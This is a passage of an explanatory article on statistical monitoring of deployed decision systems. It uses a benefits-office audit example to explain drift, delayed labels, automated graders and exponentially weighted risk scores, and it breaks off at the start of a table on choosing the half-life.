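# Time-decayed risk scores and CUSUM tests for monitoring deployed decision systems

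## What it means to monitor risk over a system's lifetime

Monitoring the risk of a deployed decision system means repeatedly measuring the harm it does in service. These systems make or recommend decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, which payment looks fraudulent, or which patient needs a doctor first. Before deployment, someone usually tests the system on past cases and judges whether its share of harmful mistakes is low enough to accept. That judgement applies to the cases, software and surroundings of the time. Two simple statistics help to show whether it still applies later. The time-decayed risk score averages past measurements, giving older ones less and less weight. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence that risk has risen and triggers an alarm when the sum grows too large.

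### Why an approval goes out of date

Suppose an office uses software to decide housing benefit claims. If a large employer closes, many more applications may arrive from people with irregular incomes, whom the software handles badly. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct outcomes stays the same. That relation can change too. If parliament amends the entitlement rules, an application that deserved a refusal last month may deserve a payment this month, and software that learned the old rules will get it wrong. Dolin and colleagues reserve the term concept drift for this case. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses the same term for any change in the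 joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so a reader has to check which meaning is intended. An auditor who sees harmful errors rise cannot tell from the count alone which kind of change caused the increase.

The software may also change. If a vendor replaces the model inside the product, the version in use is no longer the one that passed the test. People adapt to the system too. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of payment fraudsters who move from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots. In a benefits office, claimants may learn which wording gets an application through, and caseworkers who have come to trust the software may stop checking it.

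A model's performance can decline even when nobody changes the model. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which their models, decision thresholds and intended use stayed fixed. All four performed worse in service than in validation. One predicted which inpatients would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranked a patient who needed intensive care above one who did not, fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The decline tracked missing and delayed input data much more closely than it tracked patient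 demographics. This is observational evidence by a single author from a single organisation, so the size of the decline may differ elsewhere. Its direction is less surprising, because *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022) reported that quality fell over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs.

Few developers plan how to monitor their systems after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had such a plan.

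### What practitioners say they lack

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that people in the field run into. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 attendees from the institute's AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column of the table below adds an example for a benefits office.

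| Category | Question | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of claims decided wrongly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and of high quality? | Whether caseworkers understand its reasons |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Forged documents that pass its checks |
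| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Refusals without the explanation the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on homelessness in the region |

A harmful-error rate belongs under functionality, a category in which Rao and colleagues observe that practitioners seemed more troubled by how to monitor than by what to monitor. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. They had trouble detecting drift, often had no verified correct answers to check a system's output against, and found that long-term tracking took effort. One asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and another said it is often unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

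Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools in all six categories, and they stress that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. They also suggest that suitable methods may already exist in research outside AI but be overlooked. This seems likely for functionality monitoring, since factories have faced much the same problem for a century.

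The workshops provide limited evidence because the organisers worked from notes of what attendees said. These notes show where practitioners feel unequipped, but they don't measure how often monitoring fails. The report also focuses mainly on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning. Still, a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, again found gaps in monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, and the institute now plans to examine monitoring and logging practices.

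### A benefits office with a daily audit

The arithmetic of monitoring is easiest to follow with fixed numbers. Suppose that the office's software decides 1,000 claims a day. Auditors draw 200 of those claims at random and check each decision by hand. They record a harmful error when the decision was wrong and damaged the claimant, for instance by refusing money to someone entitled to it. (Assume that they finish the same day. Real outcomes often arrive late.)

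While the system works as accepted, 2% of its decisions are harmful errors. This rate is the baseline risk, written p0, and somebody knowingly accepted it at approval. It means 20 harmful errors a day, of which the audit catches 4 on average. If something changes and the rate doubles to 4%, the system makes 40 harmful errors a day, and the audit catches 8 on average. Each day that nobody notices the change, 20 more people receive a wrong decision than at baseline.

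Because the auditors choose the 200 at random, the error rate among them is a fair estimate of the rate among all 1,000. Complaints would give a worse estimate, since people who complain are not a random sample of claimants.

The daily error count varies widely around its average. If the error rate stays at 2%, the audit still finds six or more errors on about one day in five. If the rate rises to 4%, the audit finds five or fewer on about one day in five. A single day's count is therefore often not enough to distinguish a healthy system from one that has become twice as harmful.

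### Estimating the risk and detecting a change

Someone reading the audit figures may want to estimate the current harmful-error rate, which gives a number with a margin of error. They may also want to detect whether the rate has risen above the baseline. Detection results in a decision to raise an alarm or keep watching, and that decision can be mistaken.

A higher estimate of the current error rate can come with weaker evidence that the rate has changed. If today's audit finds seven harmful errors among 200 claims, the best estimate from today's data alone is 3.5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. That is well above the 2% baseline, but it is weak evidence of a change, because a system still running at 2% would produce seven or more errors on about one day in nine. If ten days of audits find 60 harmful errors among 2,000 claims, the estimate is lower, at 3%, but the evidence of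 a change is much stronger. At the baseline rate, the expected number of errors is 40 with a standard deviation of about 6, so 60 is more than three standard deviations too high.

No statistic can settle whether a rate of 3% is tolerable. Dolin and colleagues build that judgment into their proposal, which treats monitoring as a set of hypothesis tests with stated error rates. In the test for degraded performance, the user first sets how large a drop is acceptable. The tests compare a batch of data from before deployment with a batch from after it. An office that audits every day has to repeat the comparison every day, and each repetition adds another chance of a misleading result.

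### Steps, ramps and spikes

How quickly a monitor can catch a change depends a good deal on the shape of the change. The table shows the true harmful-error rate, in percent, over ten days for three invented cases, each with a change on day 4. The last column gives the number of harmful errors above the baseline of 20 a day.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
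| Step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 140 |
| Ramp | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Spike | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60 |

A step is a lasting jump, such as one a faulty software release might cause. Khan and Sadaoui call this sudden drift and give the example of the change in consumer behaviour at the start of COVID-19.

A ramp is a gradual rise, within which researchers on data streams distinguish incremental drift from gradual drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes incremental drift as a slight change at each step in the process that generates the data, whereas in gradual drift an old and a new process coexist until the new one takes over. The daily error rate can climb the same way in both cases, so someone who watches only that rate can't tell them apart. Ramps may well be the common case in practice, since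 Kopanitsa saw the clinical systems decline gradually. They are also hard to catch, because by day 4 of the ramp the expected audit count has risen only from 4 to 4.8.

A spike is a brief rise in risk that ends by itself, perhaps because a data feed failed and someone restored it. Nobody can tell a real spike from an unlucky draw using one day's audit. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off random deviations from the definition of drift, which is sensible for anyone deciding whether to retrain a model. But in a real spike the risk did rise, and in the table 60 people bore the consequences.

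Auditors also never see rows as clean as these. Their daily counts for the step might be 3, 5, 4, 6, 9, 7, 5, 9, 8, 12. The average doubles from 4 to 8 after day 3, yet day 7 has the same count as day 2.

### From factory charts to software

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Labs, dealt with the same kind of noise in telephone equipment. In May 1924 he sketched the first control chart in a memorandum. The chart plots a measurement over time around a centre line, with limits usually three standard deviations away, and a point outside the limits signals a need to look for a cause. In 1954 E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations across many measurements. In 1959 S. W. Roberts introduced a chart of the exponentially weighted moving average, the same kind of average as the time-decayed risk score. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*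 (2025) recounts how these methods spread from manufacturing to healthcare and machine learning. In software, they typically track whether a model's answers are right or wrong. The Early Drift Detection Method of 2006, one of the descendants that Khan and Sadaoui survey, measures the distance between successive errors and signals drift when that distance falls far enough below its best past level.

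Under Shewhart's rule, the benefits office would raise an alarm on any day when the audit finds ten or more harmful errors, because three standard deviations above the baseline average of 4 is 9.9.

A false alarm is an alarm raised while the risk is still at its baseline. At a baseline of 2%, ten or more errors occur on about 0.75% of days. That would be an acceptable error rate for a single test, but a test run daily gives a false alarm every 134 days on average. Engineers therefore prefer to state the average run length to false alarm (ARL0), which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when the risk has not changed. Here an observation is one day's audit, but it could also be one audited claim.

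Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. After a step to 4%, the count reaches ten on about 28% of days, so the alarm takes 3.6 days on average, counting the day it sounds. At 20 a day, the extra harmful errors harm about 71 people in that time.

In the noisy series for the step, the rule performs worse than it does on average. No daily count reaches ten until day 10, the seventh day after the change began. By then, the previous six days had already produced 44 harmful errors, compared with the 24 predicted by the baseline, an excess of about four standard deviations. The rule cannot detect this accumulated excess because it judges each day separately.

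## Turning decisions into a stream of risk measurements

To add up evidence over several days, the office first needs a series of values of the risk signal, x_t, which measures the harm at step t. Somebody has to decide what counts as harm, how long a step lasts, and which claims go into which series. No formula can make up for a bad decision here, because a monitor reacts only to changes that affect x_t.

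### Harm and its severity

The office's definition of a harmful error leaves out wrong decisions in the claimant's favour, which cost the taxpayer instead. It also doesn't measure how severe an error is, since x_t is 1 both for a payment that is ten euros short and for a refusal that ends in an eviction.

The office could weight errors by severity. Suppose that nine in ten harmful errors are minor and get a weight of 0.1, while one in ten is severe and gets a weight of 1. The average harm per claim at baseline is then 0.02 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.0038. If the severe share grows to three in ten while the error rate stays at 2%, the weighted average nearly doubles, to 0.0074, while a plain count of errors would not change.

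The drawback of weighting is noise, because a few rare cases now dominate the signal. If all errors double, the plain daily share from 200 audits rises by about two of its standard deviations, but the weighted average rises by only 1.2 of its own standard deviations. The office would need about three times as many audits to see the doubling equally clearly. Someone also has to justify the weights, and revising them later changes x_t even if the system stays the same. A reasonable compromise is to keep the plain count as the main signal and run a second series for severe errors alone.

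Keeping x_t between 0 and 1 is useful for any measure, because several monitoring methods require a bounded signal. An office that measures harm in money can cap the loss per claim and divide by the cap.

### Claims or days

A step can be one audited claim, in which case x_t is 0 or 1 and a day has 200 steps. It can also be one day, in which case x_t is the share of that day's audited claims with harmful errors.

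If each step is one claim, an alarm can come in the middle of a day, but only if the auditors enter results as they go. Daily steps are easier to report, but they cause trouble when the number of audits varies. If staff shortages cut one day's audit from 200 claims to 50, a formula that treats all days alike gives each of those claims four times the usual influence. Every later figure also depends on the unit chosen, since a false alarm every 134 days is the same rate as one every 26,800 audited claims.

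Longer time steps reduce noise but delay the alarm, since a weekly figure isn't available until the week ends. It makes sense to store the result for each claim so that the office can compute either daily or weekly shares.

### The noise in a daily audit

If each audited claim independently has a probability p of being a harmful error, the share of errors among n claims has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.02 and n = 200, this is √(0.02 × 0.98/200) = 0.0099, or 0.99 percentage points. The typical day-to-day noise is therefore about half the 2% baseline. To halve this noise, the office would have to audit four times as many claims.

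| Claims audited per day | Harmful errors found at 2%, on average | Standard deviation of the daily share | Rise to 4%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.98 points | 1.0 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.99 points | 2.0 |
| 1,000 (all) | 20 | 0.44 points | 4.5 |

Some noise remains even if the auditors check every claim, because a system with a constant 2% risk might make 15 errors on one day and 24 on another.

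These figures assume that the auditors pick claims at random. Many organisations don't learn about mistakes this way. A lender, for instance, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two effects of incomplete feedback. If neither the delay nor the choice of cases depends on the model or the outcome, the estimated error rate is only out of date. If what people observe depends on the model's decision or the outcome, the estimate is biased, and collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the bias. An office that relied on complaints or appeals would have this problem.

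### Groups inside the average

Suppose claimants with irregular incomes make up 5% of cases, and their harmful-error rate doubles to 4% while everyone else's stays at 2%. The overall rate becomes 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4% = 2.1%. The expected number of errors in the daily audit rises from 4 to 4.2.

Nobody will notice a rise of 0.1 percentage points in time, because the office would need about 176,000 audited claims, or 882 days of audits, for it to reach three standard deviations. If the office keeps a separate series for the group, it needs only 441 audited claims from that group. A random daily sample of 200 claims contains about ten from the group, so this takes 44 days. Auditing all 50 of the group's daily claims and 150 of the others cuts the time to nine days. The office must then weight the two error rates by 5% and 95% to compute the overall rate, whose standard deviation grows only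 from 0.99 to 1.09 points.

An experiment in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows the same dilution. Li monitored quality scores for 1,498 answers by AI assistants, sorted into six topics, and lowered quality on one of five scoring criteria in one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the decline, even when a strong automated judge scored 30% of the answers. A monitor with a separate series for each topic and criterion detected it at the same sampling rates, though not in every run.

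The overall average is still useful because it can rise even when no group is treated worse. Suppose the error rate is 11.5% for claims from people with irregular incomes and 1.5% for all other claims, or 2% overall. If a large employer closes and the first group grows from 5% to 25% of claims, the overall rate doubles to 4%. Neither group's error rate changes, but 20 more people a day receive a harmful decision.

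Each additional series also adds false alarms. If ten independent series each raise one every 134 days on average, the office gets one about every 14 days. Li counters this by dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among the series, which makes each one slower to react. So an office should split its claims only where it has reason to expect different risks or a duty to protect a particular group.

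### Outcomes that arrive late

So far the auditors have finished their checks on the same day. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that the true outcome of a decision typically arrives after 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and after 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Clinical outcomes can take years. Researchers call the confirmed outcome a label.

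A monitor that uses labels cannot detect a change until labels from after the change arrive. A better statistic can reduce the amount of data the monitor needs, but it cannot make the labels arrive sooner. If the benefits office had to wait 60 days for each result, Shewhart's rule would still need 3.6 days of data on average to catch a step to 4%, so the alarm would sound almost 64 days after the step. By then, about 1,270 additional people would have received a harmful decision, compared with 71 without the delay.

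*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this on a simulated mental-health classifier that handled 300 cases a day. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A detector that received labels instantly responded soon after the decline began, and one that received them a week late lagged by several steps of 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alarm within the simulated period.

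Late labels also arrive unevenly. A customer may report a stolen card within days, while a disputed purchase may take months to settle. An analyst who files outcomes under the day they arrive will see a jump in errors whenever a backlog clears. It is safer to file them under the day of the decision and compare batches at the same age, such as 60 days.

### What proxies can detect

While they wait for labels, organisations watch quantities that may move with the error rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) sorts these proxies into seven types. The table adds an example of each for the benefits office.

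| Proxy | In a benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | How many claims the software rates as doubtful | Can stay the same while decisions become wrong |
| Distribution of inputs | Incomes and household sizes of applicants | Moves in harmless shifts too |
| Model uncertainty | How confident the software is | A model can be confidently wrong |
| Disagreement between models | A second model's decisions on the same claims | Both models can fail alike |
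| Operational signals | Complaints, overrides by caseworkers | Lag by days or weeks, and react to staffing or policy |
| Early outcomes | Appeals that finish quickly | May not resemble the slow ones |
| Substitute labels | Verdicts from fixed rules or another model | Need regular checks against true outcomes |

The first two types cannot detect concept drift in the narrow sense, such as a change in the entitlement rules. If the same applications keep coming in after the change, the software computes the same scores with the same confidence, but some of its decisions are now wrong. Any statistic computed only from inputs and model outputs therefore keeps its old distribution. Complaints and early appeals can reveal the change because they contain some information about outcomes.

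Solozobov tested three proxies, for scores, inputs and uncertainty, on 590,540 online payments from a public fraud dataset. The payments covered 182 days, and 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and used it for the next five 30-day windows. In one scenario he added growing noise to three input variables, and in another he also changed fraud labels. In both, the combined proxy score departed from its undisturbed level in all five windows. In a third scenario he left the inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The proxies did not move in any of the five windows.

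The successes are less impressive than they look. In the first window with noisy inputs, the model's F1 score, a combined measure of missed frauds and false accusations, was 0.179, against 0.178 without the noise. Yet the health score for the inputs dropped from 0.95 to zero, the worst possible value. The proxy had detected a change that had not yet made the model worse at finding fraud. Solozobov could also compare each disturbed series with an undisturbed copy, which nobody running a real system can do.

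The same study tracks an "evidence sufficiency" score, which combines how complete, recent, reliable and representative the evidence is. In a simulated period without new labels, the score fell by day 60 to 0.418 without drift and to 0.242 under concept drift. These values depend heavily on decay rates and weights that Solozobov chose, so they illustrate how evidence ages but don't transfer to other systems.

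His credit study used 1,370,742 loans from Lending Club, an American loan platform, divided into 11 yearly windows. He trained a model on the 2008 loans, monitored it with four proxies through 2018, and again deliberately altered inputs and labels. When he flipped up to 25% of the loan-default labels and left the inputs unchanged, every proxy stayed exactly at its baseline value in all ten monitored years. As he acknowledges, proxies that don't use labels cannot respond to such a change, so the result mainly confirms that no labels had leaked into the monitors.

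In the undisturbed loans, borrowers and lending standards changed so much over the decade that two of the four monitors were already over their thresholds in 2009, and all four were from 2012 onwards. A monitor that stays over its threshold can't warn of further changes. This is a severe test, because few lenders would keep a model from 2008 unchanged for ten years, but it shows that natural change can overwhelm a proxy's signal. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with true labels to catch changes that proxies miss.

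### Combining audits with an automated grader

Proxies are cheap but can mislead, and audits are trustworthy but scarce. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from an automated grader. In the benefits office, a language model could grade all 1,000 decisions while the auditors check their usual 200. The estimate of the error rate is then

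a + η(g_U − g_A),

where a is the share of errors the auditors found, g_A is the share the grader flagged among the same 200 claims, and g_U is the share it flagged among the other 800. The factor η, which is zero or more, sets how much weight the grader gets.

Suppose the auditors find 2.0% errors, and the grader flags 2.5% of the audited claims and 3.0% of the others. With η = 0.5, the estimate is 2.0% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 2.25%. The grader's higher rate on the unaudited claims suggests that the auditors drew a batch with slightly fewer errors than usual, so the estimate moves up. If the grader flags too many claims, it does so in both groups, and the excess cancels on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the auditors choose claims at random and η depends only on earlier data.

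A bad grader can still add noise. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions. At the best value of η, about 0.49, the standard deviation of the daily estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.77 points, as if the auditors had checked about 330 claims. At η = 1, the standard deviation is 1.00 points, so the office would gain nothing from grading 800 more claims. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate η continually from a window of recent data.

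Their monitor computes a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the normal risk by more than a chosen tolerance. The bounds remain valid however often someone looks at them. Because the average covers the whole period, a late change takes time to show. If the office has run for 100 days at 2% and the rate then jumps to 4%, the average needs 34 more days to exceed 2.5%, even before allowing for noise.

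In the experiments, each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabeled cases for the grader to score. In the first test, the researchers gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, and its true average risk crossed the limit at step 600. A monitor using both true labels and the grader raised an alarm at about step 760, and one using only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm in the period studied. In the second test, a small language model received harder questions from step 200, and its average risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the grader and about step 530 without it.

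The gain is modest, about 30 or 40 steps out of delays of 160 to 250, and depends on the grader. Across five graders in the question-answering test, the average alarm time ranged from step 509 for the weakest to step 450 for the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the weakest grader's alarm came at step 528, which is hardly better than using no grader.

### Where to spend the audits

An office can also vary how many claims it audits. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks how to allocate a limited number of audits to detect a rise in risk quickly. In this setting, inputs are free but each true label costs money.

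Two costs make up the delay. The first is the evidence itself. If τ is the highest acceptable risk and r the risk after the change, one audited claim supplies on average

h(r) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

units of evidence, and the monitor needs about ln A of them, where a larger A means rarer false alarms. With τ = 2%, r = 4% and A of one million claims, that is 13.8/0.0079, or roughly 1,740 audited claims. The office would take nine days to collect them at 200 a day, and less than two days if it audited everything.

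The second delay is the wait for the next audit. If an organisation audits one case in every hundred, a change just after an audit goes unobserved for 99 cases. Cao proves that when audits are scarce, no rule that schedules them from past audit results alone can avoid this wait. The worst-case delay of any such rule is, to a first approximation, at least ln A/h(r) + 1/b cases, where b is the share of cases audited in normal times. The 1/b term is only five claims for the benefits office, which hardly matters, but it is 1,000 decisions for a company that checks one in a thousand.

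A rule that monitors the inputs can avoid most of the wait. When the inputs look unusual, it audits every case, and it raises an alarm based only on those audits. Cao proves that such a rule removes the 1/b term to first order in a model where a harmful change also shifts normally distributed inputs by a fixed amount. The inputs alone never justify an alarm, because similar shifts in inputs can accompany either lower or higher error rates. In Cao's income data, a model trained on Californians had an error rate of 17.1% in California. Average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in Washington, DC, and 27.8% in South Dakota.

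Cao also simulated monitoring with census data on income and travel time, using audit budgets of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. When the inputs shifted harmfully, the best of three schedules based on past audits took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect the change as the input-triggered rule. When the error rate rose without a shift in the inputs, the ranking reversed. On the travel-time task with the smallest budget, the input-triggered rule missed the change in all 500 runs of 200,000 cases, while a schedule based on past audits missed it in 2 runs and a hybrid of both missed it in 49.

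The hybrid seems the sensible default, but it needs a cap on label requests. The label budget applies only to normal conditions, and after the harmless shift to Washington the input-triggered rule requested more than 99.7% of all labels. An office with staff for 200 audits a day can't follow such a rule for long. The theorems should also be checked independently, because Cao discloses that language models helped develop the proofs.

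### When the grader changes

Some organisations skip the audits and use the automated grader's verdicts directly as x_t, so errors in the grader become errors in the measured risk. The grader described above, which catches 80% of harmful errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions, flags 2.6% of claims when the true rate is 2%. This discrepancy is harmless as long as the grader's error rates stay constant. If a vendor update causes the grader to wrongly flag 3% of sound decisions, the measured rate jumps to 4.5% although the benefits software works as before. An update can also hide a real change. If the true rate doubles to 4% just as the grader starts to catch only 40% of harmful errors, the measured rate stays at 2.6%.

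Updates of this size happen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a proposal-scoring pipeline that switched from one version of a Mistral model to the next. With nothing else changed, the switch replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on essay scoring and found that strictness shifted in all five but in no consistent direction, contrary to the common assumption that newer models are stricter.

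The combined estimate of Zhang and colleagues handles this fairly well, because the auditors' new labels correct for the grader's errors every day. If wrong flags rise from 1% to 3%, the estimate stays unbiased, but its standard deviation grows from 0.77 to 0.94 points, which removes most of the grader's benefit. The correction fails if the office grades the audited claims with the old version and the rest with the new one.

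Li proposes a separate check that uses an anchor set of cases with fixed human labels, which the current grader rescores at regular intervals. A change in the monitored system cannot affect these old cases, so if the grader's scores on them move, the grader has changed. After an alarm about the system, the monitor waits for a set period and attributes the alarm to the grader if the anchors also raise one. Li tested this by giving the grader a stricter scoring instruction, which made a healthy system look worse. With 200 anchor cases, one scored after every fifth new case, the monitor correctly attributed the alarm to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another.

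The anchor cases have to reveal a change in the grader before that change triggers a false alarm. In a test with an artificial shift, Li used only 50 anchor cases and scored one after every twentieth new case. The monitor then wrongly attributed the grader's change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the false alarm came long before the anchor scores provided enough evidence.

People can also check the grader on new cases. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the operators give a panel of raters about 300 machine-written explanations each week, and revise the grader's instructions if the grader agrees with the panel's majority much less than the average rater does. Rao and colleagues say it is still an open question how much human checking an automated monitor needs.

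Human auditors' judgments can also drift, for example after new training or a change of staff. To detect this, the office can put some old claims back into the daily audit, unmarked, and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. If parliament changes the entitlement rules, however, the old verdicts are no longer correct, and the auditors have to judge the whole anchor set again.

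## Computing the time-decayed risk score

One day's audit is too noisy to judge alone, so the office needs a way to combine the days. The time-decayed risk score does this with a single line of arithmetic:

R_t = γR_(t−1) + (1 − γ)x_t.

Here x_t is today's share of harmful errors, R_(t−1) is yesterday's score, and the decay factor γ is the share of the old score that the office keeps. With γ = 0.9, a score of 2.0% followed by a day with 3.0% errors becomes 0.9 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 3.0% = 2.1%, a tenth of the way from the old score to the new measurement. The office doesn't have to look up older audits, because yesterday's score already includes their results.

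Statisticians call this an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). They usually write λ for the weight of the newest measurement, so their λ = 0.1 is the same as γ = 0.9 here.

### How the weights fade

Yesterday's score came from the same formula, and so did the score of the day before. Substituting each into the next gives

R_t = (1 − γ)[x_t + γx_(t−1) + γ²x_(t−2) + … + γ^(t−1)x_1] + γ^t R_0,

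where R_0 is the starting value. With γ = 0.9, today's audit has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the previous day's 8.1%. The powers of γ in the bracket add up to (1 − γ^t)/(1 − γ), so the measurements have a combined weight of 1 − γ^t and the starting value has the remaining γ^t. All the weights together make 1. The score is therefore a true weighted average, and the office can read it as an error rate.

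The half-life is the number of steps after which a measurement counts half as much as it did when new. Solving γ^n = 1/2 gives n = ln 2/(−ln γ), which is 6.6 days for γ = 0.9. The most recent seven days then carry 52% of the weight.

### Why the score settles at the true risk

Suppose that the risk signal has the same value r every day. Subtracting r from both sides of the formula gives

R_t − r = γR_(t−1) + (1 − γ)r − r = γ(R_(t−1) − r).

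Each step therefore multiplies the gap between the score and r by γ. After t steps,

R_t − r = γ^t(R_0 − r).

Because γ is less than 1, γ^t shrinks towards zero, so the score converges to r from any starting value without overshooting.

If the score stands at 2% and the input jumps to a constant 4%, the gap is 2 points at first, 1 point after 6.6 days and 0.2 points after 22 days. Closing 99% of any gap takes ln 100/(−ln 0.9), or 44 days. The formula never discards a measurement completely, but at this setting anything older than six or seven weeks has almost no effect on the score.

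### What noise does to the score

Real audit results vary even when the risk stays constant. If each day's share has mean r, averaging both sides of the formula shows that the score's mean follows the same equation as before, so it converges to r. The score itself keeps fluctuating around r because each new audit moves it.

The size of the fluctuation follows from the weights. If the daily shares are independent and have the variance σ², the variance of the score is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

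Var(R_t) = σ²(1 − γ)²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2t−2)) = σ² × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) × (1 − γ^(2t)).

The last factor soon approaches 1, which leaves a variance of σ²(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.9, this is σ²/19, the same variance as a plain average of the last 19 days. A daily share has a standard deviation of 0.99 points at baseline, so the score's standard deviation is 0.99/√19, or about 0.23 points.

The formula assumes that the daily shares are independent, and it understates the score's standard deviation when they are positively correlated. For example, if a difficult batch of claims takes several days to work through, each day's share might have a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's, with the correlation fading geometrically after that. The standard deviation of the score would then be 0.30 points instead of the 0.23 given by the formula.

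The office can also update the score after every audited claim, with x_t equal to 0 or 1. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, monitor a classifier's errors this way. The variance of a single claim is p0(1 − p0), which gives a standard deviation of 14 points at a 2% error rate. Anyone who programs their method should check the formulas, because their pseudocode omits the square root and uses p0(1 − p0) as the standard deviation. At a 2% error rate, this makes the standard deviation seven times too small and puts the alarm limit far too close to the baseline.

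### An alarm limit for the score

Roberts's chart of 1959 compares the average with control limits. For a rise in risk, the rule is to raise an alarm when

R_t > p0 + L × (standard deviation of R_t).

With L = 3, the benefits office gets a limit of 2% + 3 × 0.227 points = 2.68%.

Suppose the error rate doubles to 4% when the score is 2%. After n days at the new rate, the expected score is 4% − 2% × 0.9^n. It is 2.54% on the third day and 2.69% on the fourth, when it just passes the limit. The table shows the score for the audit counts from the earlier step example, in which the error rate doubled on day 4.

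| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors found | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Score (%) | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 2.80 | 3.12 |
| Expected score (%) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.54 | 2.69 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 3.04 |

The audits found fewer errors than expected on day 7, and the score did not pass 2.68% until day 9, the sixth day after the change began. Shewhart's rule took one day longer, so the score's advantage in this series is small.

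*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives average delays for both methods on normally distributed measurements, with every chart adjusted to give a false alarm once in 500 observations. To detect a shift of two standard deviations, the size of the doubling at the office, a Shewhart chart needs 7.3 observations on average and a score with γ = 0.9 needs 4.4. For a shift of one standard deviation, the figures are 54.6 and 10.3, so the advantage of averaging grows as the change gets smaller. These delays apply to the office only approximately because the audit counts are slightly skewed.

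### Choosing the half-life

A longer half-life makes the score steadier, which allows a limit closer to the baseline, but it also makes the score change more slowly. The next table shows both effects for the daily audit. In each row, the limit is three standard deviations above 2%.

| γ | Half-life (days) | Standard deviation (points) | Limit | Days until the expected score passes it, at 4% | The same, at 3% |
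|---|---|---|---|---|---|
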